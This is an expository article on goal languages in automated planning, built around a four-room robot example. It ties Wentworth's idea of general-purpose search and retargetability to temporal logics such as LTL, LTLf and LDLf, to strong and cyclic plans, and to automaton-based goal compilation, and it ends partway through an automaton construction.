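# Goal Languages as a Measure of How General a Search Process Is

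## Search, goals and environments

In computer science and artificial intelligence, a search process is a procedure that takes a description of a situation and a goal, and returns a plan for achieving the goal. Route planners and chess programs both contain one. The generality of a search process can mean several things, and one way to make it precise is to look at which goals the process accepts. Some processes accept only a destination, while others accept an order of events, something to avoid, a preference, or an ordinary English sentence. A process's goal language is the set of all goals it accepts, together with their meanings.

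An environment consists of the possible states, the available actions, and the rules for how actions change states. Researchers in automated planning, a branch of AI that builds search processes, call a written description of an environment a planning domain. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions in an environment. A goal specification, or goal, determines which trajectories succeed or which are better than others.

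### A robot and four rooms

A robot stands in a hall with three doors, which lead to a store, a kitchen and an office. Those rooms have no other doors. At each step the robot goes through one door, so the environment has four states, one per room, and six actions, three out of the hall and three back into it. Suppose the robot's owner wants one of the following.

- End in the office (the office goal).
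- Visit the store, then the office, and never enter the kitchen (the errand).
- The same, preferably ending in the hall (the errand with a preference).
- "Tidy the office" (the tidying goal).

A breadth-first search lists the rooms one door away from the start, then the rooms two doors away, and so on, until it finds the goal room. For the office goal, it stops after one round with a one-step plan. In a large building the lists get long, so programmers prefer methods such as A*, which keeps a list of unfinished routes and always extends the one with the smallest sum of distance covered and estimated distance remaining.

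The robot completes the errand in three steps, going to the store, back to the hall, and on to the office. Its final room isn't enough to determine success, because a robot that walks straight to the office ends up in the same place but fails the errand. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, can express goals like this. With the added preference, a fourth step back into the hall improves the plan, but the three-step plan still succeeds.

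The search has no defined target for "tidy the office" yet, because the environment records where the robot is but nothing about the papers on the floor. The owner could add papers, shelves and actions for picking things up, but somebody would still have to decide which arrangements count as tidy.

### One search, many goals

*What's General-Purpose Search* (johnswentworth, 2022), a post on the forum LessWrong by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, defines a general-purpose search process by the range of goals it accepts. The process takes any problem or goal from a "fairly broad range" and returns a plan that solves the problem or does well on the goal. Wentworth's example is a man named Benito, whose job over a couple of years included finding housing for 13 people on two days' notice, shipping books abroad by Christmas and setting moderation policies for the forum. People can give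 Benito almost any task and he will work out how to do it. Wentworth notes that this ability includes gathering information and carrying out plans as well as making them.

johnswentworth's definition requires a search process to solve only a broad range of problems, "ideally in some realistic environment", rather than all of them. Solving every problem that has a short description is NP-hard, because those problems include every puzzle whose answers are easy to check, and nobody knows a fast method for all such puzzles.

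He regards retargetability as the key property of such a process, meaning that its user can change the goal without changing the search. A* accepts any start and end point in a network, so if the goal changes from "office" to "kitchen", the same procedure returns a different route. Retargetability also helps within a search. Someone looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle looks for routes to Sacramento or San Francisco on the way, and each of those is a smaller problem of the same type, which the same procedure can solve with new end points. The robot's errand likewise divides into a search for the store and a search from the store to the office, both on a map without the kitchen.

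Efficient search depends on heuristics, rules of thumb about where to look first, and heuristics are specialised. Straight-line distance, for example, helps with finding a route on a road map but not with moderating an online debate. If every new goal needed new heuristics, retargeting a search process would achieve little. In discussing this difficulty, johnswentworth gives two answers.

A search process can produce its own heuristics by dropping some of the constraints and solving the easier problem that remains. If it ignores the walls of a maze, for example, the shortest path is a straight line, and the length of that line helps guide the search through the real maze. Heuristics also tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal. Straight-line distance works for most pairs of places on the same road map because the roads are the same for every trip.

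The second answer holds for goals of one type, but it is less clear how far it extends beyond them. Leon Lang writes in a comment under the post that the pattern appears at least for similar goals, such as "reach city X" for different cities. The pattern already fits the errand less well, because a robot that prefers rooms close to the office will put off the store, which it has to visit first. The problem is worse for chess engines. Their tables of solved endgames are built for a player who wants to win, and would be of little use to one who wanted to finish with as many pawns as possible. With the new goal, the engine could still look ahead in the same way, but it would lose much of what makes it strong.

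### Two dimensions and three questions

A search process can be general in the goals it accepts without being general in the environments it accepts, and vice versa. A controller for the four-room robot with the floor plan built in might accept many kinds of errands, including ones with orders of visits, forbidden rooms and preferences, but be useless in the building next door. An ordinary route planner works on any road map but accepts little beyond a destination. Benito is general in both respects.

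johnswentworth's definition names only goals. Thane Ruthenis, in the top-rated comment under the post, brought up the other dimension. Agents in the real world keep meeting circumstances for which they cannot have memorised a response, and if failure is fatal, this pushes directly towards general search. The push is strongest, he added, when selection favours agents that thrive in entirely unfamiliar environments, and he suspects that human intelligence arose that way. It is a conjecture, offered without evidence, but johnswentworth accepted that the point had been missing from his post.

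Part of a goal can also be moved into the environment. "Never enter the kitchen" is part of the errand, but the owner could get the same effect by deleting the kitchen from the robot's map. A planner that accepts only destinations as goals will then avoid the kitchen, even though it can't be given that rule as a goal. So comparing two processes by their goals requires holding the environment fixed, or at least tracking what has been moved into it.

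For any one process, goal and environment, there are then three separate questions.

1. Can the user state the goal? This depends on the goal language. A process that accepts only destinations has no way to take in the errand as it stands.
2. Can the process solve it? This depends on the environment and on the process. Lock the office door, and the owner can state the office goal exactly as before, but no plan achieves it. A plan may also exist that the process fails to find.
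3. At what cost? Starting from the hall, the robot has a free choice of three doors at every odd-numbered step and must go back at every even-numbered one. That makes 9 possible trajectories of three steps and 59,049 of nineteen steps, while the number of rooms stays at four. A search that keeps track of rooms stays cheap, and one that checks whole trajectories one by one soon does not.

People easily confuse two meanings of "accepts a broad range of goals", which can mean that the process can take the goals as input or that it usually finds a plan for them. A program that accepted every English sentence and always answered "no plan found" would have an enormous goal language, but nobody would call it a general search process. johnswentworth's wording requires a plan that works, so his "range" has to mean a range of goals, most of which the process can solve.

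### Instructions dressed up as goals

A process can accept a wide range of inputs without being a general search process. A program interpreter, which carries out a program's instructions one at a time, accepts any program in its language but does no searching. Judged only by the range of inputs it accepts, it would seem more general than every planner.

A program is the wrong type of input for this measure. McCarthy (1959), in *Programs with Common Sense*, drew the relevant distinction when he proposed the "advice taker", a program that its users would improve by telling it about its surroundings and what they wanted from it. People instruct a machine mainly with a sequence of commands, but they instruct a human mainly by describing the situation and adding a few commands that say what is wanted. McCarthy granted that commands have advantages: a machine carries out a procedure faster if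 it is already laid out, and the machine needs no previous knowledge. Descriptions let the instructor rely on what the listener already knows, and their effect depends less on the listener's prior state.

In the four rooms, the instruction "pass the office door" works if the robot starts in the hall but fails if it starts in the kitchen. The goal "be in the office" works from either room, because a search finds the extra step through the hall. Somebody without a floor plan can read every step from "pass the store door, come back, pass the office door", but not from "be in the store at some point, later in the office, never in the kitchen", because those steps depend on how the rooms connect. A goal specifies what somebody wants and leaves the search to find how to achieve it. Logic programmers similarly divide a single algorithm into a logic part (what to compute) and a control part (how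 to compute it).

The distinction between what a goal asks for and how to achieve it is a matter of degree, and the errand is a mixed case. If the owner sends the robot to the store only because the office has run out of paper, then "visit the store" already specifies part of how to get paper. If the environment included paper, the owner could ask for paper in the office, and the search would find the trip to the store by itself. A language for goals about whole trajectories can always express such instructions. In the extreme case, a goal specifies every step, and the search process acts as an interpreter.

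A more philosophical version of the objection is that any behaviour counts as pursuing some goal, namely the goal of behaving that way. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made this point about coherence arguments, which aim to show that a sufficiently rational agent must act as if it maximised the average value of some utility function (a rule that assigns a number to each outcome). To construct such a function for any agent, let $U(h,a)=1$ if the agent would take action $a$ after history $h$, and $U(h,a)=0$ otherwise, for every $h$ and $a$. The agent then gets the highest possible score at every step whatever it does, even if it is a robot that shuttles between hall and kitchen until its battery dies.

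Shah concluded that maximising some utility function does not make a system goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* states the argument's two premises, that every behaviour maximises some utility function and that not every behaviour is goal-directed. It accepts this argument as technically sound but holds that the argument misses an important connection between coherence and goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* agrees with the central step, that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that ranks that history above all others.

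To write down the scoring function $U$ for the shuttling robot, one has to list what the robot does after every possible history. That list is already the complete policy, so the search has nothing left to find. A goal language that allowed arbitrary scores for arbitrary histories would contain a "goal" for every possible behaviour. It would look maximally general, but only because its goals could spell out each behaviour in full. The number of goals in a language is therefore a poor measure of generality by itself, and the measure should count only goals that a user can state without knowing the plan.

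Another borderline case passes that test but still doesn't look like search. Oliver Sourbut, commenting on johnswentworth's post, objected that the definition seems to cover matrix inversion for least-squares problems. In these problems, we have a table of numbers $A$ and a list of targets $b$, and we want the $x$ that minimizes the sum of squared differences between $Ax$ and $b$. If the inverse exists, the formula $x=(A^{T}A)^{-1}A^{T}b$ gives the answer directly. The user states the goal but not how to reach it, and the procedure returns the best solution without comparing any candidates. Sourbut would call this a powerful heuristic and reserve "search" for algorithms that propose candidates and evaluate them.

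The disagreement is partly about the meaning of "search", which is unsettled. *Searching for Search* observes that some algorithms unambiguously qualify as search, but that the general class is much harder to define. The two definitions also differ in what they describe. Sourbut's is about the steps inside the procedure, while johnswentworth's is about its inputs and outputs, and he uses the evaluation of consequences only to check whether the plan is good. On johnswentworth's definition, matrix inversion can count as a search process with a tiny goal language, though Sourbut allowed that the phrase "fairly broad range" might be enough to exclude it. The range of goals that matrix inversion can handle is narrow. If the goal is the best $x$ with no negative entries, a natural requirement when the entries are quantities of goods, the formula in general no longer gives the answer.

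## From goal states to goals about whole histories

Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2020), in *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains*, treat a goal as the set of trajectories that succeed. The syntax of a goal language (the rules for what a user may write) is then a way to specify such sets, and some languages can specify more of them than others.

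### Lists of facts and Boolean formulas

The simplest language in common use comes from STRIPS, a planning system that Fikes and Nilsson described in 1971. A state is a list of the facts that are true in it, and any fact missing from the list is false. An action has preconditions, a list of facts it adds and a list of facts it deletes. In the four rooms, "enter the office" has the precondition *hall*, adds *office* and deletes *hall*. The goal is also a list of facts, and a plan succeeds if all of them are true in the state where the plan ends.

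This language cannot state the goal "end in the store or the office". Every fact on the list would have to be true in both rooms, and no fact is, so the list would be empty. But the robot satisfies an empty list in any room, including the kitchen. Lists can express only six of the 16 possible sets of rooms: the four single rooms, all the rooms together (the empty list), and no room at all (any list that names two rooms).

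Boolean formulas, which join facts with "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$) and "not" ($\neg$), can express all 16. With finitely many facts, a formula can describe any one state completely, and "or" can join the descriptions of whichever states the user wants. No language can express more goals when only the last state counts. But Boolean formulas still can't express the errand, because a formula about the last state doesn't distinguish a robot that visited the store from one that walked straight to the office.

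### Linear temporal logic

Formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Pnueli introduced for checking computer programs in 1977, describe a sequence of states. *The Planning Spectrum* (Pistore and Vardi, 2011) uses a version for planning in which the sequence is infinite and each formula is true or false at each step $i$, counting from 0. Facts, "not" and "and" work as before, applied to the state at step $i$, and LTL adds two operators.

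- $\mathsf{X}\varphi$ ("next $\varphi$") is true at step $i$ if $\varphi$ is true at step $i+1$.
- $\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$ ("$\varphi$ until $\psi$") is true at step $i$ if $\psi$ is true at some step $j\ge i$, and $\varphi$ is true at every step from $i$ up to $j-1$.

"Eventually" and "always" are abbreviations: $\mathsf{F}\varphi$ stands for $\mathit{true}\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi$, and $\mathsf{G}\varphi$ stands for $\neg\mathsf{F}\neg\varphi$ (at no later step does $\varphi$ fail). A trajectory satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. The errand becomes

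$$\mathsf{F}(\mathit{store}\wedge\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{office})\;\wedge\;\mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{kitchen}.$$

A trajectory that begins hall, store, hall, office satisfies the first half, because *store* is true at step 1 and *office* at step 3. A trajectory that never visits the store fails it.

Writing the errand as a formula also shows that the English description was imprecise. A robot that visits the office, goes to the store and then returns to the office satisfies the formula. An owner who wants the robot to stay out of the office until it has been to the store needs a different first half, $(\neg\mathit{office}\;\mathsf{U}\;\mathit{store})\wedge\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{office}$.

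For this errand, the robot now also needs some memory of where it has been. It is in the hall at both step 0 and step 2, but it should go to the store the first time and to the office the second. A rule that chooses a door by looking only at the current room can't do both.

### Trajectories that end

Most plans are finite, but LTL was originally defined over infinite sequences of states, so "end in the office" has no literal translation. The nearest candidates are $\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{office}$ (get there at some point) and $\mathsf{FG}\,\mathit{office}$ (get there and stay forever). No trajectory in the four rooms satisfies $\mathsf{FG}\,\mathit{office}$, because the robot goes through a door at every step.

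LTLf keeps the syntax of LTL and applies it to finite trajectories. The main change is that $\mathsf{X}\varphi$ now requires a next step to exist. At the last step $\mathsf{X}\varphi$ is false for every $\varphi$, even for *true*, so $\neg\mathsf{X}\,\mathit{true}$ is true at the last step and nowhere else. Baier and McIlraith, in *Planning with Temporally Extended Goals using Heuristic Search*, give the last step its own symbol, *final*. An ordinary final-state goal is then $\mathsf{G}(\mathit{final}\rightarrow\mathit{office})$, where the arrow means "if … then". Their example of a goal beyond LTL is

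$$\mathsf{F}(p\wedge\mathsf{X}\mathsf{X}\,\mathit{final}),$$

which requires $p$ two states before the plan ends. If $p$ is *office*, then hall, office, hall, store succeeds. An infinite trajectory has no end from which to count back.

Finite trajectories also remove the distinction between $\mathsf{GF}\varphi$ ("again and again") and $\mathsf{FG}\varphi$ ("from some point on, always"), as De Giacomo and Vardi show in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. On an infinite trajectory, a robot that shuttles between hall and office forever satisfies $\mathsf{GF}\,\mathit{office}$ but not $\mathsf{FG}\,\mathit{office}$. On a finite one, each formula is true exactly when $\varphi$ is true at the last step, because there is no later step at which $\varphi$ could hold or fail.

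Neither logic contains the other as it stands, but De Giacomo and Vardi translate LTLf into LTL by adding a single fact that is true while the plan is running and always false once it ends. Whether a language can state a goal therefore depends partly on which facts the environment records.

They also show that LTLf can describe the environment itself. Each action has a formula for its precondition, such as $\mathsf{G}(\mathsf{X}\,\mathit{enter\text{-}office}\rightarrow\mathit{hall})$, which means that whenever the next action is to enter the office, the robot is in the hall now. Other formulas give the effects of each action, keep every other fact unchanged, and allow exactly one action per step. A plan exists exactly when some trajectory satisfies all of these formulas together with the starting state and the goal. This construction moves the environment into the formula, whereas the previous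 section moved part of a goal (the kitchen ban) into the environment. However, a formula about a single trajectory can't express that an action was possible at a step where the robot did something else.

LTLf is in everyday use in planning. PDDL, the field's usual language for writing environments and goals, has included constraints on trajectories since version 3.0, and *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces* identifies LTLf as the basis of these constraints.

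### Looking backwards

Pure-past LTL replaces the two operators with their mirror images. "Yesterday $\varphi$" ($\mathsf{Y}\varphi$) is true at a step if there is a previous step and $\varphi$ was true there. "$\varphi$ since $\psi$" ($\varphi\,\mathsf{S}\,\psi$) is true if $\psi$ was true at some step up to now and $\varphi$ has been true at every step after it. The abbreviations are "once" ($\mathsf{O}$) and "historically" ($\mathsf{H}$), which mirror "eventually" and "always". A trajectory satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the last step. The errand turns into

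$$\mathsf{O}(\mathit{office}\wedge\mathsf{O}\,\mathit{store})\;\wedge\;\mathsf{H}\,\neg\mathit{kitchen},$$

and Baier and McIlraith's goal shrinks to $\mathsf{Y}\mathsf{Y}p$.

De Giacomo et al. (2020), in *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, report that the pure-past logic has the same expressive power as LTLf, so it adds no new goals. A past formula leads to an exponentially smaller automaton (a step-by-step checking machine) in the worst case. But rewriting it as an equivalent LTLf formula is "quite expensive", so only users who state the goal in the past tense to begin with benefit from the smaller automaton. Because tools disagreed on notation, Favorito (2020), in *A Standard Grammar for Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, proposed a common syntax for this family of logics.

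### Every second step

Suppose the owner wants the robot's lamp on at every even step (0, 2, 4 and so on) and doesn't care about the odd ones. This goal is easy to describe and check, but Wolper (1983) proved in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive* that no LTL formula expresses it.

With $p$ for "lamp on", the formula $p\wedge\mathsf{G}(p\rightarrow\mathsf{X}\neg p)\wedge\mathsf{G}(\neg p\rightarrow\mathsf{X}p)$ is too strict. It forces the lamp to alternate, so it excludes a lamp that is always on, which also meets the goal. The formula $p\wedge\mathsf{G}(p\rightarrow\mathsf{X}\mathsf{X}p)$ is too strict as well, because if the lamp is on at step 1, it must also be on at step 3.

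Wolper's proof considers trajectories on which the lamp is on for the first $i$ steps, off at step $i$, and on at every later step. He shows that a formula containing $n$ "next" operators has the same truth value on all such trajectories with $i>n$. He proves this by induction on the structure of the formula.

- A single fact: $p$ is true at step 0 on all of them.
- "Not" and "and": if the parts don't depend on $i$, neither does the whole.
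- "Next": $\mathsf{X}\varphi$ with the failure at step $i$ has the value of $\varphi$ with the failure at step $i-1$. Since $\varphi$ has one "next" fewer, $i-1$ is still large enough.
- "Always" and "until": these depend on the value of the smaller formulas at each later starting point. As long as the failure is more than $n$ steps ahead, all starting points give the same value, so adding another one changes nothing.

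Now take a formula that supposedly states the lamp goal, and two consecutive values of $i$, both larger than its number of "next" operators. One failure falls on an even step and the other on an odd step, so the formula should reject one trajectory and accept the other. It gives both the same answer. (Wolper's "until" is slightly weaker than the one above, as it doesn't require $\psi$ ever to come true, but with "eventually" and "always" available each version can define the other.)

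In the original four rooms, the owner can state the goal after all. A robot that starts in the hall is there at every even step and never at an odd one, so $\mathsf{G}(\mathit{hall}\rightarrow p)$ requires $p$ at every even step. This stops working if the robot can also wait where it is, because it can then be in the hall at an odd step. Wolper handles the general case by extending LTL with "there is some fact $q$ such that". The goal is then that some $q$ is true at step 0 and alternates from then on, and that $p$ is true whenever $q$ is. Reasoning in this extended logic takes an enormous amount of computation, so he preferred to add new operators defined by simple grammars, which by his measure make reasoning no harder.

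Regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text, can express the lamp goal as "$p$, then anything, repeated for ever". On finite trajectories, $(\mathit{true};\mathit{true})^*$ describes trajectories of even length, which De Giacomo and Vardi list among the properties that LTLf can't express. The extra power comes from the star, which means "repeat any number of times". LTLf matches precisely the *star-free* expressions, which have complement ("everything that does not match") instead of the star. Star-free expressions can't count in twos, but they can express some patterns that are usually written with a star. *Languages recognised by finite semigroups, and their generalisations* (2020) notes that "only $b$s" in a text of $a$s and $b$s is the complement of "anything, then an $a$, then anything".

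Regular expressions are awkward for writing goals, though. *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) points out that they lack a direct "not" and "and". LTL can add the errand's kitchen ban in one clause, but a regular expression has to repeat it before, between and after the two stops: no kitchen, store, no kitchen, office, no kitchen.

Linear dynamic logic (LDL, or LDLf on finite trajectories) combines the two. Its formulas include facts, "not" and "and", plus two operators that contain a regular expression $\rho$. The formula $\langle\rho\rangle\varphi$ is true at a step if some stretch of the trajectory starting there matches $\rho$ and $\varphi$ is true where the stretch ends. The formula $[\rho]\varphi$ is true if $\varphi$ is true at the end of every matching stretch. *Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics* (2018) describes them as guarded versions of "eventually" and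 "always". If the guard is $\mathit{true}^*$, which matches any stretch, the ordinary operators come back. The lamp goal is

$$[(\mathit{true};\mathit{true})^*]\,p,$$

or "after every even number of steps, the lamp is on". De Giacomo and Vardi translate every LTLf formula into LDLf in linear time, and they give LDLf the full power of regular expressions.

### Uncertain outcomes

So far, each plan has determined a single trajectory. Suppose the office door may stick, so when the robot tries it, either the door opens or the robot stays in the hall. One plan then has many possible trajectories, and a formula alone no longer determines whether the plan succeeds. The goal must also specify which of those trajectories have to satisfy the formula.

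Planners call a plan *strong* if every possible trajectory reaches the goal and *weak* if at least one does. Neither is much use with a sticking door. No strong plan for reaching the office exists, because the door might stick every time, and a plan that tries once and gives up is already weak. The owner wants the robot to keep trying. In a *strong cyclic* plan, the goal stays reachable whatever has happened so far, so only an endless run of bad luck can prevent success.

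Pistore and Vardi generalise this with a game. A hostile player, A (for "all"), and a friendly player, E (for "some"), take turns deciding how actions turn out. Each turn lasts a finite number of steps, except the last, which continues forever. A goal is a formula preceded by a sequence of turns, and a plan meets the goal if E can make the formula true however A plays. $\mathsf{A}$ alone gives strong plans, $\mathsf{E}$ alone gives weak ones, and $\mathsf{AE}$, applied to reaching a state, gives strong cyclic ones.

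Their example uses three blocks. Stacking them may topple the tower, and someone may bump the table during a wait. For the goal "build the tower, then take it apart", a plan that quits after the first collapse satisfies $\mathsf{E}$, and one that starts over after each collapse satisfies $\mathsf{AE}$. The goal "have the tower stand forever from some point on" can also be achieved under $\mathsf{AE}$, but not under $\mathsf{AEA}$, because a hostile player who moves last can bump the table.

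Pistore and Vardi prove that every sequence of turns, finite or infinite, is equivalent to one of eight, so longer sequences don't keep adding finer grades of success. They separate the eight on a tree in which every step has two possible outcomes, which amounts to tossing a coin forever. The goals in the table build on their formulas, with $h$ for heads and $t$ for tails. Each goal can be met under the turns in its row, but not under any stricter ones.

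| Turns | Who decides the tosses | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathsf{A}$ | hostile player throughout | every toss shows heads or tails, $\mathsf{XG}(h\vee t)$ |
| $\mathsf{AEA}$ | friendly player once, in the middle | heads at some point, $\mathsf{F}h$ |
| $(\mathsf{AE})^\omega$ | alternating for ever, hostile first | heads again and again, $\mathsf{GF}h$ |
| $\mathsf{AE}$ | hostile first, friendly for the rest | only heads from some point on, $\mathsf{FG}h$ |
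| $\mathsf{EA}$ | friendly first, hostile for the rest | heads on the first toss, $\mathsf{X}h$ |
| $(\mathsf{EA})^\omega$ | alternating for ever, friendly first | heads first, and again and again, $\mathsf{X}h\wedge\mathsf{GF}h$ |
| $\mathsf{EAE}$ | hostile player once, in the middle | heads first, and only heads from some point on, $\mathsf{X}h\wedge\mathsf{FG}h$ |
| $\mathsf{E}$ | friendly player throughout | never tails, $\mathsf{G}\neg t$ |

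For plain reachability goals, the eight reduce to three: strong, strong cyclic and weak. As soon as the friendly player gets a turn, it can reach the goal if that is still possible, and nothing afterwards can undo it. Goals of the form "always $q$" reduce to $\mathsf{A}$, $\mathsf{EA}$ and $\mathsf{E}$, because as soon as the opponent gets a turn, it can make $q$ false if that is still possible, and nothing afterwards can undo the violation.

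A single sequence of turns governs the entire formula, which Pistore and Vardi regard as the strongest limitation of their language. This causes no problem for the errand with a sticking door. Under $\mathsf{AE}$, a plan that might ever lead into the kitchen fails, because no continuation can undo a violation of "never". But an owner might want the store visit guaranteed and the office visit only attempted until it succeeds. Putting $\mathsf{A}$ in front would require a guarantee for the office visit too, while $\mathsf{AE}$ would leave the store visit without one.

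"Endless bad luck" is also ambiguous. Ruling it out can mean that each outcome has some unknown probability above zero, and the plan must succeed with probability one. Or it can mean that if the robot takes an action in the same state infinitely often, every possible outcome occurs infinitely often, and the plan must succeed on every such trajectory. Aminof and colleagues show that the two readings agree for reachability goals but not for temporal ones. Their counterexample has three places in a row, left, middle and right. The only action in the middle leads to either end, and the only action at an end leads back to the middle. The goal is to be on the left at some point and on the left again two steps later. Under the first reading, this eventually happens with probability one. Under the second, the plan fails, because the trajectory left, middle, right, middle, repeated for ever, uses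 both outcomes infinitely often and never meets the goal. Aminof and colleagues found the two readings confused in algorithms published in 2013, 2018 and 2019. Two members of the group co-wrote the 2018 paper.

### What "more expressive" means

One goal language is more expressive than another if it can define every set of trajectories that the other can, and at least one more. To show that the weaker language can't define a goal, it is enough to find trajectories that a formula for the goal must distinguish but that formulas in the weaker language can't, such as the two robots that end in the office or Wolper's two lamps. For finite trajectories, the order from least to most expressive is lists of facts, Boolean formulas, LTLf (equivalent to pure-past LTL), and LDLf (equivalent to regular expressions). If outcomes are uncertain, the same definition applies to sets of branching trees, where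 each tree contains all the trajectories that one plan could produce.

Logicians have an independent description of the top two levels. LTLf defines exactly what first-order logic can state about a sequence, using phrases such as "there is a step after this one at which…". LDLf defines what monadic second-order logic can state, which adds "there is a *set* of steps such that…". The steps where Wolper's alternating $q$ holds form such a set. *Automata Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (Smith and Vardi, 2021) gives the same pairing for LTL and LDL. LDL cannot express "visit the store exactly as often as the office" if visits can go on without limit, since regular expressions can't keep an unbounded count.

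This definition of "more expressive" ignores the length of formulas. If trajectories are limited to twenty steps, for example, there are finitely many of them, and an LTLf formula can define any set of them by spelling out each trajectory step by step with "next". Under such a limit, LTLf and LDLf define the same goals and differ only in how long the formulas are.

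## How a temporal goal is turned into a goal state

A search that accepts only goal states can't use the errand directly as its goal, because the room the robot is in doesn't show whether the errand is done. The usual solution is to add to each state a record of how much of the errand the robot has completed. The search can then look for a state whose record shows that the errand is done.

*TIDE* (Suprun, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard approach in three steps. A program first translates the formula into a finite automaton that accepts exactly the trajectories satisfying it. It then combines the automaton with the environment into a product, whose states are pairs of an environment state and an automaton state that records progress on the formula. Finally, it searches the product for a path to a pair whose automaton state is accepting.

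### The errand as a search among pairs

An automaton for the errand needs four states. It reads the robot's room at every step, starting with the hall at step 0, and changes state as follows.

| Automaton state | reads *hall* | reads *store* | reads *kitchen* | reads *office* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. waiting for the store (start) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 2. waiting for the office | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
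| 3. done (accepting) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4. kitchen entered | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Four rooms and four automaton states make 16 pairs, of which the robot can reach 11. The other five are contradictory, such as the pair in which the robot is in the store but still has to visit it.

| Pair | Fewest moves from the start | One move leads to |
|---|---|---|
| hall, 1 | 0 | store, 2; kitchen, 4; office, 1 |
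| store, 2 | 1 | hall, 2 |
| office, 1 | 1 | hall, 1 |
| kitchen, 4 | 1 | hall, 4 |
| hall, 2 | 2 | store, 2; kitchen, 4; office, 3 |
| hall, 4 | 2 | store, 4; kitchen, 4; office, 4 |
| office, 3 | 3 | hall, 3 |
| store, 4 | 3 | hall, 4 |
| office, 4 | 3 | hall, 4 |
| hall, 3 | 4 | store, 3; kitchen, 4; office, 3 |
| store, 3 | 5 | hall, 3 |

Breadth-first search works on this table as it did on the floor plan. It starts at (hall, 1) and first reaches a pair with automaton state 3 in the third round. The path is hall, store, hall, office, so the shortest plan has three moves. A robot that walks straight to the office arrives at (office, 1), which isn't accepting.

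The pairs also provide the memory the errand requires. The hall appears in four pairs, and a rule based on the pair can send the robot to the store from (hall, 1) and to the office from (hall, 2). Since no move leads out of automaton state 4, a search can drop the four pairs that contain it and work with the other seven.

Changing the goal changes only the automaton. If the owner wants the robot to stay out of the office until it has been to the store, one cell of the first table changes, so that reading *office* in state 1 leads to state 4, which now stands for any violation. The same construction works for LDLf, because finite automata accept exactly the sets of trajectories that regular expressions describe. Wolper's lamp goal, for example, needs an automaton that alternates between an even and an odd state and moves to a third if the lamp is off at an even step.

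### Writing the automaton into the planning domain

A planner usually receives a description of the environment, not a list of all its states, which may be far too long to write out. So a translator adds the automaton to the description, and the planner generates the pairs it needs as it searches. Baier and McIlraith add one new fact for each automaton state and extend the effects of each action to keep these facts correct. For example, "enter the store" gets the extra effect "if *waiting for the store* is true, delete it and add *waiting for the office*". The new goal is that the fact for some accepting automaton state is true at the end.

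A planner checks the condition of an effect before the action, whereas the automaton reads the state after it. For each action, the translator must therefore work out what has to be true beforehand for a formula to be true afterwards, a calculation called regression. This is trivial for "enter the store", but the result can grow exponentially for a long combination of facts. Baier and McIlraith bound the size of the translated domain by $O(n\,|Q|\,2^{\ell})$, where $n$ is the number of actions, $|Q|$ the number of automaton states and $\ell$ the size of the largest transition condition.

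The number of automaton states can also grow exponentially. For the goal "visit each of $n$ rooms, in any order", a single automaton needs $2^n$ states, one for every set of rooms already visited. In this case, the growth can be avoided by building a separate two-state automaton for each room and requiring all of them to accept, so ten rooms take 20 automaton states instead of 1,024.

Baier and McIlraith wanted goal states because the fastest planners relied on heuristics for reaching them. TLPlan, an older planner for temporal goals, used *progression*, which keeps track of the part of the formula still to be satisfied. In the errand example, the part left after the store visit is "eventually the office, never the kitchen". Progression works well for "never" because the planner can discard a plan as soon as it breaks the rule, but it gives little guidance on how to achieve an "eventually".

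FF, a heuristic planner, solved 13 of 16 translated problems from a robot domain and ran out of memory on the other three. TLPlan solved ten of the 16. On the hardest problem that both solved, FF took 0.07 seconds and TLPlan took 17.52 seconds, or 0.40 with extra hand-written guidance. However, FF's plan had 32 actions and TLPlan's had 14. The automata had between 2 and 37 states, so these goals were far from the worst case.

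*FOND4LTLf* is a related tool for environments with uncertain outcomes. *FOND Planning for LTLf and PLTLf Goals* (2020) describes how the tool keeps the environment and the automaton as distinct machines inside one planning domain and runs them separately, so it never computes their product in advance.

### How large the automaton can get

Three types of automaton matter here, and they differ in what may happen when the automaton reads a state.

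- A *deterministic* automaton has exactly one next state.
- A *nondeterministic* automaton may have several possible next states, and it accepts a trajectory if some series of choices ends in an accepting state.
- An *alternating* automaton can also require several next states at once, all of which must accept the rest of the trajectory.

Nondeterminism can make an automaton smaller. For the goal "at some point the lamp is on, and exactly ten steps later the robot is in the office", a nondeterministic automaton needs 12 states, because it can guess which step with the lamp on is the right one and then count to ten. A deterministic automaton has to track which of the last ten steps had the lamp on, which takes $2^{10}$ states plus one for success, or 1,025.

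De Giacomo et al. give the worst-case sizes for a formula of length $n$.

| Automaton | LTLf or LDLf | Pure-past versions |
|---|---|---|
| alternating | linear in $n$ | linear in $n$ |
| nondeterministic | exponential | exponential |
| deterministic | double exponential, $2^{2^{O(n)}}$ | exponential, $2^{O(n)}$ |

If every action has a certain outcome, a nondeterministic automaton is enough, because the search can choose the automaton's guesses together with the actions. If an office door may stick, a guess about when the robot will arrive can turn out wrong even if the plan is good. The standard construction then uses a deterministic automaton, which can add a second exponential increase in size for LTLf goals but not for pure-past goals.

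The saving comes from a 1981 result on reading trajectories in reverse. Let $Q$ be the states of an alternating automaton. When the automaton is in state $q$ and reads $a$, a Boolean formula $\delta(q,a)$ over $Q$ specifies which states must accept the rest. For a remaining trajectory $\tau$, let $\mathrm{Acc}(\tau)$ be the set of automaton states from which $\tau$ is accepted. If nothing remains, this is the set of accepting states. If one more state $a$ stands in front of $\tau$, then

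$$\mathrm{Acc}(a\tau)=\{\,q : \mathrm{Acc}(\tau)\text{ makes }\delta(q,a)\text{ true}\,\}.$$

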